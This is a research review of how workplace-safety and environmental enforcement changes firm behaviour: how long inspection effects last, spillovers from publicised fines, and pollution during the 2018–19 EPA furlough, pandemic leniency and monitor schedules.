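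Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, which covers the inspection year and the next three years. It estimates that each inspection reduced injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries, with a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimate is conservative because it ignores the inspections OSHA later made in the comparison group. Correcting for them raises the estimated reduction and probably explains much of the gap between 4% and 9%.

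Both figures are totals over several years, so they give only indirect evidence of how quickly the effect faded. These workplaces had about five serious injuries a year. If all 2.4 prevented injuries had fallen in a single year, that year's injuries would have dropped by about 45%, more than twice the reduction Li and Singleton found. The 9% estimate therefore suggests that the effect lasted well beyond a year. The 0.8 injuries in the more conservative estimate are only about 16% of one year's total, so an effect that lasted only a year could easily account for them.

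Unlike the California study, the federal one relied on injuries that employers reported to OSHA. Employers might have reported fewer after an inspection to avoid another, or more because the inspector made them improve their records. Johnson and colleagues checked this by leaving out every workplace that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping. The effect of being randomly selected for inspection rose from 3.5% to 4.0%, which suggests that better record-keeping had made the benefit look a little smaller.

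### Choosing where to send inspectors

Under Site-Specific Targeting, OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rate in a single year, two years before the inspections. A very high rate in one year is partly bad luck, so many of the workplaces OSHA inspected would have improved anyway. Johnson and colleagues estimated how many more injuries it could have prevented with the same number of inspections.

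The researchers trained two machine-learning models on a random half of the workplaces in the inspection lottery and tested them on the other half, repeating this 250 times with different halves. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and the other predicted how many an inspection would prevent. The inputs included several years of injury records, hours worked, industry, location and previous inspections.

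Inspecting the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most injuries would have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual policy. Inspecting those where the most injuries were likely to happen would have averted nearly as many. The second policy is much easier to adopt because an agency needs only ordinary records and doesn't have to run an experiment.

The gain did not depend much on hindsight. Johnson and colleagues also trained the models on only the 2001 to 2006 target lists and applied them to the 2007 to 2010 lists. At the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, being drawn for inspection reduced serious injuries by 0.79 a year, compared with 0.97 when the models were trained on all ten years.

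A policy based on the number of injuries favours large workplaces, where the earlier studies found that inspections had little or no effect. Those studies measured percentage changes, which helps reconcile the findings. Preventing 3% of injuries at a plant with 40 a year spares more people than preventing 20% at a plant with three, but a 3% change is hard to detect.

However, better statistics can't help with employers who hide injuries, because the new models are still trained on employers' own injury reports. An essay in The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argued that targeting by reported injury rates led OSHA to many workplaces that only looked dangerous, while it missed grave dangers elsewhere. The estimated gain also assumes that uninspected workplaces would behave the same way under any targeting policy.

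### Half-lives of a year, two years or more than five

An inspection's half-life is the time its effect takes to fall by half. None of these researchers estimated one, so the last column of the table gives rough values that their results imply.

| Researchers | Workplaces | Reduction in injuries | What happened later | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Small firms in dangerous industries, California, 1996–2006 | 9.4% | No rebound within five years | About five years or more |
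| Gray and Scholz | Large manufacturing plants, 1979–85 | 15–22% after a penalty | No rebound within three years | More than three years |
| Haviland and colleagues | Single-site manufacturers, Pennsylvania, 1998–2005 | 19–24% a year after a penalty | A reported rebound after two years | About two years |
| Li and Singleton | Workplaces near the federal cutoff | About 20% | No effect detected after the first year | About a year |
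| Johnson and colleagues | Workplaces in the federal lottery, 2001–10 | 4–9% of serious injuries | Only totals over four or five years | Seven months to two years if the effect began at 20%, longer if it began smaller |

To interpret the last row, suppose the effect began at 20%, as near the cutoff, and then faded at a constant rate. An average of 9% over five years would imply a half-life of a little under two years, and an average of 4% over four years would imply about seven months. But if the effect began at only 9%, the five-year average of 9% would mean it did not fade at all.

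The studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of inspections. Gray and Scholz measured the effects of inspections that ended in a penalty, as did Haviland and colleagues, and a penalty usually means the inspector found something serious to fix. The California and federal lottery studies averaged over all inspections, including those of plants with nothing much wrong. That could explain why their effects are smaller, but not why they last longer.

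Changes in the comparison group can also look like decay. In the federal lottery, the share of undrawn workplaces that OSHA had inspected rose from zero in the year of the draw to 28% four years later. As these workplaces became safer, the gap between them and the drawn workplaces would have narrowed even if the drawn workplaces had kept up every improvement. The same may have happened near the cutoff, because a workplace just below it one year could land on the list the next, while recently inspected workplaces were exempt for at least two years.

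The estimates are also imprecise, so they may not conflict. Li and Singleton detected no effect in the second year, but their estimate is compatible with a benefit that shrank by half, and the California results are compatible with a slow decline. The studies that used random selection probably deserve the most weight. They suggest that the effect lasts several years rather than vanishing within one, although the federal result from the analysis specified in advance makes this less certain.

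All of these workplaces knew that inspectors might return, so the half-lives measure how quickly the effect of one visit fades while an agency is still inspecting. The effect might fade faster if inspections stopped altogether.

### Whether plants keep following a rule after a citation

In *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues studied whether plants kept following particular rules, rather than injury counts. They selected 91 OSHA standards that inspectors often cite and found 23,499 inspections of manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2002 in which inspectors cited a serious violation of at least one. They then checked the plants' later inspections over ten years for another violation of the same standard.

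OSHA's records show few repeat violations, but they may miss some. Of the violations OSHA cited in manufacturing between 1992 and 2012, only 1.5% were officially "repeat" violations, and in only about 1 in 250 did inspectors find that the employer had never fixed the original problem. For most of that period, a violation counted as a repeat only if it occurred within three years of the first. Many later inspections could also have missed a recurrence because they covered only part of the plant or the inspector specialised in a different kind of hazard.

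For the median standard, 4.0% of all later inspections found a new violation. When Mendeloff and colleagues counted only planned inspections by an inspector with the right specialty, the figure rose to 7.6%. This rate exceeded 10% for about a third of the standards and 30% for two. Most plants were still complying when an inspector came back, but relapses were far more common than the official categories imply.

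One of the 91 standards covers the weekly test and other regular checks of mechanical power presses. At plants that OSHA had cited under it, 18% of later planned safety inspections found another violation. The figure was 21% for the periodic review of lockout procedures, which stop a machine from starting while someone is working on it.

In planned safety inspections, plants relapsed much more often on standards that require periodic checks than on those that require training, and least often on those that require a written plan. This fits the idea that a document can remain after people stop doing the work it describes. Plants also relapsed on physical improvements, about as often for machine guards as for periodic checks. Some of the machine guard cases may not be true relapses, because a plant could put a guard on one machine, leave another exposed and get a second citation under the same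 general standard.

The real rates are probably higher, because inspectors miss some violations. In a 1984 study, a panel of inspectors estimated that they would catch over 80% of machine guarding violations but only 20–50% of most other kinds. If inspectors notice half of all lapses in press checks, an observed rate of 18% means that about 36% of the plants had lapsed.

The share of inspections that found a relapse rose during the first few years, mainly for health standards, and then stayed fairly level until the tenth year, which does not look like steady decay. For lockout reviews, the share was 8% in the first year and between 20% and 28% from the fourth year onwards, though small samples make the yearly figures erratic. Perhaps most plants fix the problem for good while a minority soon lapse. But plants had an average of about two further inspections within ten years of each citation,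 and these visits may have kept them from getting worse. Other work by some of the same researchers found that the total number of violations grew with the time since the last inspection, as one would expect if compliance decays between visits.

The relapse rates also have no comparison figure for plants that OSHA had never cited, so it is hard to tell how much of the compliance was due to the citation. Earlier research that Mendeloff and colleagues review gives a rough idea. Between 1972 and 1983, inspectors found about half as many violations at a manufacturing plant's second inspection as at its first, and later inspections brought little further improvement.

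Larger fines did not clearly prevent relapses. In planned safety inspections and inspections that followed a complaint, plants that had paid more for violating a standard were 20–30% more likely to be cited under it again than plants that had paid the least. Inspectors read a plant's file before they visit, so they may look harder at whatever drew a heavy fine last time. But when a plant's fines for its other violations totaled more than about $20,000, relapses were 24–80% less common in three of the six types of later inspection, though not in planned safety inspections.

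Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that OSHA consider new steps to keep plants in compliance with the most important standards. But more return visits would take inspectors away from plants they have never visited, where they find more violations.

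## How inspecting one firm changes the conduct of others

The studies of single inspections compared workplaces that inspectors had visited with similar ones they had not. If a visit also makes managers at neighbouring firms more careful, both groups improve and the comparison understates the benefit. The California study is especially open to this problem because its comparison firms were in the same industries and regions as the inspected ones, so their managers would probably be among the first to hear about an inspection.

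The effect on uninspected workplaces could be large because inspectors reach so few places. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they regulate (Johnson, 2017, *Regulation by Shaming*). If an inspection reduced injuries by 20% at the inspected plant and by 2% at each of 20 neighbours of the same size, the neighbours together would account for twice as many prevented injuries as the inspected plant.

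Managers can hear about enforcement elsewhere from a local newspaper, a trade magazine, managers at other plants or their own workers. In a 2005 survey of 233 manufacturers that Johnson cites, firms that could recall more enforcement cases against others were more likely to report having improved their own environmental performance. This is weak evidence, because firms that already care about the environment may remember more cases. Events that reached only some firms provide better evidence.

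### Fines at pulp and paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large American mills that discharge wastewater into rivers and lakes. Each mill had to report its discharges every month, and regulators inspected it about once a year. A mill that broke its limits could therefore expect the regulator to find out, but had little reason to expect a fine. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

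The researchers estimated that after the regulator fined any mill in a state, the chance of a violation at each mill in that state fell by about 64% in the following year. The fined mill improved slightly more than the others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Formal warnings and orders without fines had no detectable effect on any mill. One more inspection of a mill reduced its violations, but most of that effect was gone after a year.

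A simple comparison of years with and without a recent fine shows almost the same difference, 62%, so the result doesn't depend on an elaborate model. It is based on small numbers, though, since the average state had only about two recorded violations a year. The tendency of bad spells to end by themselves probably explains little of the fall, because violations at a mill were correlated for only about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

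A harder problem is that the mills reported their own discharges, so a fine on another mill may have led them to report less pollution rather than discharge less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present and found no clear difference. This check is weakened by the requirement that inspectors discuss each visit with the mill's managers beforehand.

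### Press releases about large OSHA fines

In April 2009 OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and immediately issued a press release listing its inspector's findings, including missing guardrails. The Gainesville Times ran the story the same day. A month later OSHA told most of its regional offices to issue a release whenever penalties reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but never announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it.

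In the published version of the study, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. He looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the fined one. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit near workplaces fined just above the cutoff than near those fined just below it. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per visit for each release, a 73% reduction from the average of 2.3.

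That figure is imprecise, because the standard error in Johnson's online appendix is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a fifth to the elimination of all violations. When he widened the circle to 50 kilometres, the reduction was about 30%. Workplaces in other sectors did not change at any distance.

Serious accidents seem to have fallen too. In the 2017 draft, Johnson counted inspections that OSHA opened after a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. These were 47% less common near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. Press releases may have contributed to this difference, but they can't explain all of it. Being above the cutoff led to a press release for only about a quarter of those workplaces, so each release would have had to prevent more accidents than would otherwise have happened.

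Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. His earlier draft put the number at "at least 40". The estimates differ largely because the draft covered only workplaces within 5 kilometres, while his later presentation of the results covers those within 50 kilometres, each of which improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected it.

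The number doesn't justify replacing inspections with press releases, because it compares a release only with an inspection's effect on the inspected workplace and leaves out any effect ordinary inspections have on neighbours. OSHA also can't issue a release until it has inspected a workplace and found violations that justify a large fine. Only about 1% of inspections ended in a penalty above the cutoff, so at that rate it takes about a hundred inspections to produce one release.

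### Higher penalties in Florida

The EPA reviewed Florida's environmental agency in June 2012 and found that its penalties for high priority violators of the Clean Air Act were inadequate. Florida then raised those penalties and monitored these plants somewhat more, but did not noticeably change how it treated plants with ordinary violations. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) compared the later conduct of Florida's plants with that of plants in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina.

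Among Florida plants that had broken the rules but had never been high priority violators, noncompliance fell by 43% relative to the other states. These plants faced no higher fines unless their record got worse, so they were apparently responding to a threat. Noncompliance fell by 31% among plants that had been high priority violators. Plants with clean records had almost nothing left to improve, yet emissions fell across the whole state, by roughly 31% relative to the comparison plants. (The emissions data cover mainly larger plants.)

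Compliance rose within a year of the review, but average fines did not go up until 2014, which makes the timing a little awkward for this explanation. Plants could have noticed the extra monitoring, which began in 2013, or heard from the agency. One company wrote in its 2013 annual report that air pollution rules were becoming "increasingly stringent", after its Florida plant received a penalty four times as large as an earlier one. But Blundell did not trace how the news reached other plants, and the rise in Florida's fines relative to other states was not statistically significant. He ruled out some alternatives, such as a faster recovery from the recession in the hardest-hit counties, but the Florida result is less secure than the one from the press releases.

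### Why reviewers of the research were less impressed

Researchers at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto have reviewed the evidence on workplace safety enforcement more than once. For *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) started with 11,947 citations and kept 43 studies. They sorted the results into nine groups and found strong evidence in three. Inspections that lead to penalties encourage firms to reduce injuries, according to Safety+Health's *Government inspections and fines lead to safer workplaces, researchers claim*.

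ISHN's *Study* (2015), a trade magazine summary of what seems to be an earlier review by the same group, reports strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only "limited to mixed" evidence that the threat of them does. That rating reflects the quality and consistency of the studies and doesn't mean that the threat has no effect. The 2016 review covered only workplace safety studies published by June 2013, so it didn't include the studies of paper mills and press releases.

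The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different outcomes. Injuries depend heavily on chance, while a mill's monthly discharge is a fairly direct record of how people ran it. Johnson's evidence is statistically much stronger for violations than for accidents, which fits this explanation. But Tompa and colleagues included studies of compliance as well as injuries, so the choice of outcome can't explain all of the disagreement.

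Fear of inspection is even harder to measure. Gray and Scholz, for example, relied partly on the enforcement rate in a plant's industry, which many managers may have known only vaguely. If so, studies like theirs will show a weak average effect even when managers who do hear about enforcement react strongly.

The studies that found improvements at other firms also involved unusually large penalties. Fines at the mills averaged $48,000, and OSHA's press releases covered fines of at least $40,000, whereas the average OSHA inspection in Johnson's data led to about $4,600 in penalties. Yet size alone can't explain the press-release result, because Johnson compared the neighbours of workplaces that received nearly equal fines. At the mills, a 1% increase in fines reduced violations across the state by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would have reduced them by only about 7%. We can't tell from either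 study whether a well-publicised fine of $2,000 would have worked.

Publicity seems to matter more. Before 2009, most OSHA regions issued very few press releases, and in those regions a fine just above $40,000 had no more effect on neighbours than one just below it. In the two regions that already publicised fines above that amount, neighbours did improve. After 2009, press releases had larger effects where the main local newspaper was small, and small papers were more likely to cover them.

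A regulator can also warn firms directly about the risk of inspection. *Sending a Message* (Short, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, run with the EPA, on 20,000 building contractors in California. The contractors needed a certificate to work on older homes that might contain lead paint, but enforcement was so thin that the EPA had once planned on sixteen people for the whole country. Some contractors received a letter with basic information about the rule. Others received a letter that stressed the risk of inspection, the business advantages of a certificate or their role in protecting the community. The letter about inspections raised compliance the most, though the EPA had not increased enforcement.

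*Certainty of Punishment* cites earlier environmental research in which explicit threats reduced compliance, and suggests this is more likely when little money is at stake. The contractors also only had to get a certificate. A letter might have much less effect on whether firms carry out a weekly brake test that nobody records.

### Which firms take notice

In most of this evidence, penalizing one firm appears to change the conduct of others only if they can see the penalty. The warnings at the paper mills had no effect even on the mills that received them. Publicity can also increase the pressure on a plant already in trouble. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) found that the chance of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points when the EPA first put a plant on its air pollution watch list, and by 15 to 23 points when the agency made the list public.

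Managers also have to think the case could have been theirs. The paper mills are close to ideal in this respect, because mills in the same state make similar products, discharge the same pollutants and usually answer to the same regulator. The manager of a warehouse next to the Gainesville poultry plant may have read the same newspaper story and seen nothing in it to worry about. (AI developers would have no trouble recognising themselves in a case against a rival, but there are so few of them that a regulator might have hardly any cases to publicise.)

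Inspecting one firm may change the conduct of others even when they don't expect to be inspected next. The mills were inspected yearly and could reasonably expect a visit, but most workplaces under OSHA could not. Johnson argues that employers there mainly feared how their own workers would respond to bad publicity. Press releases reduced violations within 10 kilometres by about 75% in counties where unions were relatively common, and had no effect where unions were rare. Customers can react too. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

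Johnson also reasoned that if employers were using press releases to learn what OSHA was cracking down on, they would first fix the violations named in the release. In the published results, those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. Because the publicised kinds were less common to begin with, this was a 25% drop for them and a 15% drop for the others. The estimates are too imprecise to establish whether that gap is real, and they don't rule out that fear of OSHA itself explains some of the decline.

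The two fears are hard to separate because workers can bring in the inspectors. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that after an OSHA press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry, and by more when the news media covered it. Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter, in *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, that worker complaints trigger roughly 30% of OSHA inspections. So an employer who reads about a neighbour may be right to worry more about being inspected.

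### After the news stops

The paper mills provide the only direct measurement of how the effect on other firms fades. The 64% reduction in the first year after a fine shrank to 27% in the second. An alternative estimate, based on the size of fines, gives 61% and then 30%. If the effect faded at a steady rate, it halved every ten to twelve months, though neither second-year figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Shimshack and Ward suggest that the effect fades because mills keep revising their view of the regulator, giving recent events more weight and taking each unpunished violation as a sign that the regulator has become more lenient.

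The press releases had a more lasting effect. Near workplaces just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.42 fewer violations per visit in the first six months, 0.70 fewer in the next six, 0.37 fewer in the second year and 0.50 fewer in the third. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the effect may have declined moderately, but a half-life of ten months looks unlikely. One possible reason for the difference is that some OSHA violations need a single lasting repair, such as a new guardrail, while a mill has to control its discharge every day. OSHA also kept publishing releases about other workplaces throughout the three years, which may have maintained the threat of publicity. The improvement in Florida lasted until at least 2017, but the higher penalties were also still in place then.

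After Johnson's study period, OSHA's press releases fell from a few dozen a month to four or five. This gave researchers a chance to study the effect of less publicity, but none of these studies measured whether the neighbouring workplaces went back to their old habits. The closest evidence is research by Jonas Heese and others, which Johnson described in the same interview. It found that companies broke more regulations of many kinds after their local newspaper closed. Inspectors were presumably still at work in those towns, so firms seem to have responded to the loss of publicity alone. But a closed newspaper also stops reporting on everything else a company does, so these closures are an imperfect guide to what happens when a regulator issues fewer press releases.

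The 23 state jurisdictions issued 24 fines to paper mills in nine years, about one each on average, and most issued none. Fines were so rare that a mill could have learned almost nothing from a few years without one. Yet the effect of the last fine would have mostly worn off within about two years, even with the regulator still inspecting every mill.

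## What firms did when inspections stopped

Agencies rarely withdraw all their inspectors, and when they do, it is usually for a short time. The clearest case began on 22 December 2018, when the US federal government ran out of funding and shut down for 35 days. The EPA had enough money to work for another week, according to *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2020). The agency then sent most of its staff home from 29 December to 27 January, leaving fewer than 1,000 of its more than 14,000 employees at work.

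Plant managers could follow all of this in the news. If they had been complying because they weighed the costs and benefits, they should have cut back immediately to save money, whereas managers who complied out of habit should have kept doing so through the month.

### A month at 204 coal plants

Burning coal produces particulates, tiny specks of soot and ash that can lodge deep in the lungs. Power plants catch them with electrostatic precipitators, which use static electricity to pull particles out of the smoke. Running a precipitator takes electricity, so a plant can save money by turning it down or off, as Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025) point out in *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown*, a commentary on their research. A plant that did this would normally risk a heavy fine, but during the shutdown nearly 600 EPA inspectors were at home.

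The researchers had no daily measurements of particulates from the smokestacks, so they used satellite readings of how much haze dims the sunlight, averaged over a 3-kilometre circle around each of 204 coal plants. They calculated how much the haze changed from the weeks before the furlough to the furlough, then compared that with the change between the same dates in the five previous winters. They adjusted for weather and how much electricity each plant generated.

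Haze around the plants was 15% to 20% higher during the furlough than expected from earlier winters. Over the 57 days after the EPA's staff returned, Zhang and colleagues detected no difference from the level before the furlough. Khanna told a reporter that the increase had come "within days" (Wittenberg, 2025, *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*).

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 29% around the lower figure. Satellites can't take these readings through heavy cloud or over snow, and that winter's data include a usable reading for only about 18% of the days on which plants reported their emissions. The study also has no comparison group from the same winter, because every coal plant lost its federal inspectors at the same time. Readings from places far from any coal plant would have helped to show whether the air was simply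 hazier that January.

The satellite data showed a 15% to 20% increase in haze from all sources near the plants, including roads and chimneys. Accounts of the study, including the researchers' own, often describe this as the increase in the plants' particulate emissions. If a plant produced a fifth of the haze around it, its emissions would have had to rise by 77% to 98% to account for the change. A small decline in a precipitator's performance could cause a rise that large. If it catches 98% of particles instead of 99%, the share that escapes doubles from 1% to 2%.

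### Gases that a sensor records all day

Coal plants also emit sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Smokestack sensors measure both gases continuously and send the readings to the EPA even when its staff are not at work. The agency has used this method to monitor the gases and enforce limits on them since 1995, according to Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns*.

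Neither gas clearly rose during the furlough. Sulfur dioxide went up by about 3% and nitrogen oxides by less than 1%, and Zhang and colleagues could distinguish neither change from zero. (The sulfur dioxide estimate is loose enough to allow a rise of about 11%.)

This is the best evidence that the lack of inspections caused the extra haze. A cold spell that raised demand for electricity would have increased all three pollutants, and so would starting up an old, inefficient boiler. The two gases therefore serve as a comparison group from the same smokestack. This comparison doesn't rule out every other cause, since smoke from wood fires would add to the haze without registering on a plant's sensors.

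The researchers then looked for how plants had done it. Different grades of coal release different amounts of carbon dioxide for the same heat, and carbon dioxide had not changed, so plants were probably burning the same coal. They were also getting as much electricity from each unit of heat, so they had not switched to worse boilers. The researchers settled on the precipitators by eliminating these alternatives, but nobody observed an operator switching one off. The 2020 draft states that plants turned the devices off. The published version, Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, says more cautiously that they reduced their pollution control. It is also unclear how much money plants could save this way. The draft estimates about $22,600 per plant per day, but that figure is for scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide, and sulfur dioxide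 emissions did not clearly rise.

A harder problem is that federal staff do little of the routine checking. State and local agencies, which did not shut down, carried out about 98.5% of the checks on air polluters, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021). The EPA recommends visiting each large polluter at least once every five years. At that rate, a plant has about a 1.6% chance of a visit in any 30 days even with everyone at work, so furloughing federal staff barely changed the odds.

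Managers may have feared the EPA far more than its share of the checks would suggest. State and local agencies do most of the counted checks, which include document reviews, and a federal case can cost a company much more than a state one. Managers may also have taken the news to mean that nobody was watching. Alternatively, part of the haze may have had another cause. The plants probably responded to some degree, given the contrast between the particulates and the gases, but the size of their response is much less certain.

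The EPA sent inspectors home again during the autumn 2025 shutdown. The president of its employees' union told Planet Detroit (2025) that the inspection and enforcement arm had "largely been shuttered". Repeating the study for this shutdown would be valuable, and snow should have interfered with satellite measurements on fewer days.

Controls on sulfur dioxide are not always so stable. Karplus and Wu (2020) studied a temporary increase in scrutiny, rather than a furlough, in China, where the central government carried out month-long crackdowns in one city after another in 2016 and 2017. Operators changed how they ran their coal plants during a crackdown, and sulfur dioxide fell by 25% to 27%. It rose again once the crackdown ended, leaving no lasting improvement.

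### Relaxed enforcement in the pandemic

On 26 March 2020 the EPA announced that it did not expect to penalise firms for missing routine monitoring, testing and reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the reason. The policy applied retroactively from 13 March and ended on 31 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020). Firms still had to comply where they reasonably could and document the reason whenever they did not, and the EPA offered no leniency for intentional crimes.

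The policy applied directly to internal safety processes because it excused firms from checking themselves. In March and April 2020, firms carried out about 2,000 fewer tests of smokestack emissions than in the same months of 2019, a fall of 40%, according to *More Permission to Pollute*, a report by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network that tracks federal environmental records. This figure measures safety work directly, rather than outcomes such as haze or injuries.

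Why the tests stopped is much less clear. Tests require people on site, and many states had told people to stay at home. Some firms may have had no safe way to test, while others may have used the orders as an excuse. Water quality reporting from those two months offers a hint. Grist reported that 325 facilities told the EPA they could not submit their reports, while more than 16,500 sent neither a report nor an explanation. But that was only the fourth-highest level of non-reporting in 20 years, so much of it was probably habitual.

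The EPA Office of Inspector General found that, nationally, state and local agencies made only slightly fewer checks on air pollution than usual. But changes in checks on large polluters ranged from an 88% fall to a 234% rise. Agencies also replaced some site visits with reviews of records.

Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, tried to measure the policy's effect on pollution. They compared daily readings from late February to late April in counties with at least six factories reporting toxic releases and counties with one to five. After the announcement, fine particulates rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre in the more industrial counties relative to the others. The working paper gives this increase as about 12% in most passages and 9% in one, and a later version described by Grist gives 14%.

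Those weeks were a bad time for such a comparison because traffic was collapsing, and industrial counties differ from others in how many people drive, work from home or fall ill. Persico and Johnson adjusted for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, using phone data. When journal reviewers objected that sick workers might explain the increase, Persico left out every county with COVID-19 cases before the announcement and got similar results. Grist also reported that the gap had not appeared in March of the three previous years.

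The working paper's pollution equation also does not adjust for weather or for changes that all counties shared after 26 March, so a general rise in particulates that spring could look like an effect of the policy. The paper's results for deaths are another reason for doubt. They imply that one extra microgram of particulates nearly doubled the daily death rate from COVID-19, whereas a Harvard study cited by Grist estimated an 8% increase for people living with that much more pollution. The two measure different kinds of exposure, but a gap that large suggests that something else was happening in the industrial counties. An EPA spokesperson told Grist that the research gave "no support" to the claim that the policy had increased pollution. That goes too far, but the fall in testing is much better established than any rise in pollution.

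### Air monitors that run one day in six

Some monitoring stops and starts on a published timetable. The EPA uses monitors around a county to judge whether it meets national air standards, and many of these collect particulates only every sixth day. This saves about $20,000 a year per site compared with daily operation. The agency posts the calendar online before the year begins.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites where monitors ran once every six days. Between 2001 and 2013, the air held 1.6% more particulates on unmonitored days. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, so it can't explain the difference. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution had been above the legal standard in the previous month, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every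 day.

The most telling evidence comes from 490 sites where the monitoring ended for good. Before a monitor closed, the air was about 2% cleaner on the days it was scheduled to run than on other days. Afterwards, the scheduled days became as dirty as the rest and pollution on the other days barely changed, so monitoring had reduced pollution only on the days when it was measured.

But firms may not have been the main actors. A county passes or fails as a whole, so a single factory among several gains little by cutting back alone. Local governments have more to lose, including federal highway money, and they know the forecast. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning about bad air on days when the monitor was due to run. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy. Gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were larger in places with many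 makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and can shift output between days. So factories probably took part, but the study is better evidence about the timing of pollution than about what a firm does by itself.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated Zou's analysis with data from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was 9% higher on days when the every-third-day monitors were off, whereas Zou had found no clear gap for that group. The result for the every-sixth-day monitors was inconclusive. Both studies found that air tends to be worse when some monitors are off, but they found this for different groups of monitors.

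Even near monitors that run daily, pollution was 4% higher when they were off. These monitors have no scheduled days off for a factory to plan around. Local agencies may sometimes switch a monitor off when they expect bad air, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a method to detect this. The watchdog found no proof of bad intent at any particular site. It recommended that the EPA circulate the calendar less widely, and the EPA agreed.

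### Britain's cut in routine workplace inspections

Britain cut its inspections deliberately, and for years rather than weeks. In March 2011 the government published *Good Health and Safety, Good for Everyone*, a plan for the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, to cut routine visits by about a third, or some 11,000 a year. Routine visits would continue at construction sites, waste plants and other dangerous workplaces. They would end in lower-risk trades such as light engineering, and in some dangerous ones, including farming and quarrying, where officials thought visits did little good. Inspectors would still come after serious accidents and complaints.

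Deaths at work did not go up. Accidents killed roughly 170 workers in the year before the change and about 140 a year in the middle of the decade. But these figures can't show that the lost inspections had achieved nothing.

There are about 140 deaths a year, and chance typically moves the total by around 12 in either direction, so a 5% increase, or seven more deaths, would be impossible to detect. Reports of lesser injuries are more numerous, but in April 2012 the government stopped requiring employers to report most injuries that kept someone off work for between four and seven days. The count would have fallen that year even if workplaces had become no safer. A national survey of workers avoids this problem and also showed injuries continuing to fall gradually, but it is not detailed enough to track the particular trades that inspectors stopped visiting.

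Any effect on national injuries would also have been tiny. Suppose the 11,000 workplaces that missed a visit each year accounted for 2% of the country's injuries, and that each visit would have prevented 9% of the injuries there for five years, as the more favourable American estimates suggest. National injuries would then rise by about 0.2% in the first year and 0.9% by the fifth, too little to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in the economy.

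Any effect on firms that merely feared a visit could have been much larger, because every employer in the affected trades could read about the new policy. If they had all relaxed at once and deaths had risen by 30%, the rise would have been visible in the national total. The figures are therefore evidence against a sudden, general collapse in safety. They are less informative about a slow decline, partly because other pressures on employers grew. From October 2012 the regulator charged firms for its inspectors' time when they found a serious breach, and from 2016 courts imposed much larger fines. A better test would compare farms and quarries with dangerous trades where visits continued.

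### Cleaner air with fewer inspections

American environmental enforcement has been shrinking for much longer than any shutdown. Between 2007 and 2018 the EPA's enforcement staff fell by more than 20% and its inspections by a third, according to Zhang and colleagues. If firms kept their pollution down only because they feared inspectors, emissions should have risen over those years. At coal plants they fell, as the data behind the shutdown study show for the winters it covers:

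| Winter | Sulfur dioxide (tons per plant per day) | Nitrogen oxides (tons per plant per day) | Electricity (gigawatt-hours per plant per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 24.3 | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| 2014–15 | 19.9 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| 2015–16 | 14.2 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| 2016–17 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| 2017–18 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 14.9 |
| 2018–19 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 15.1 |

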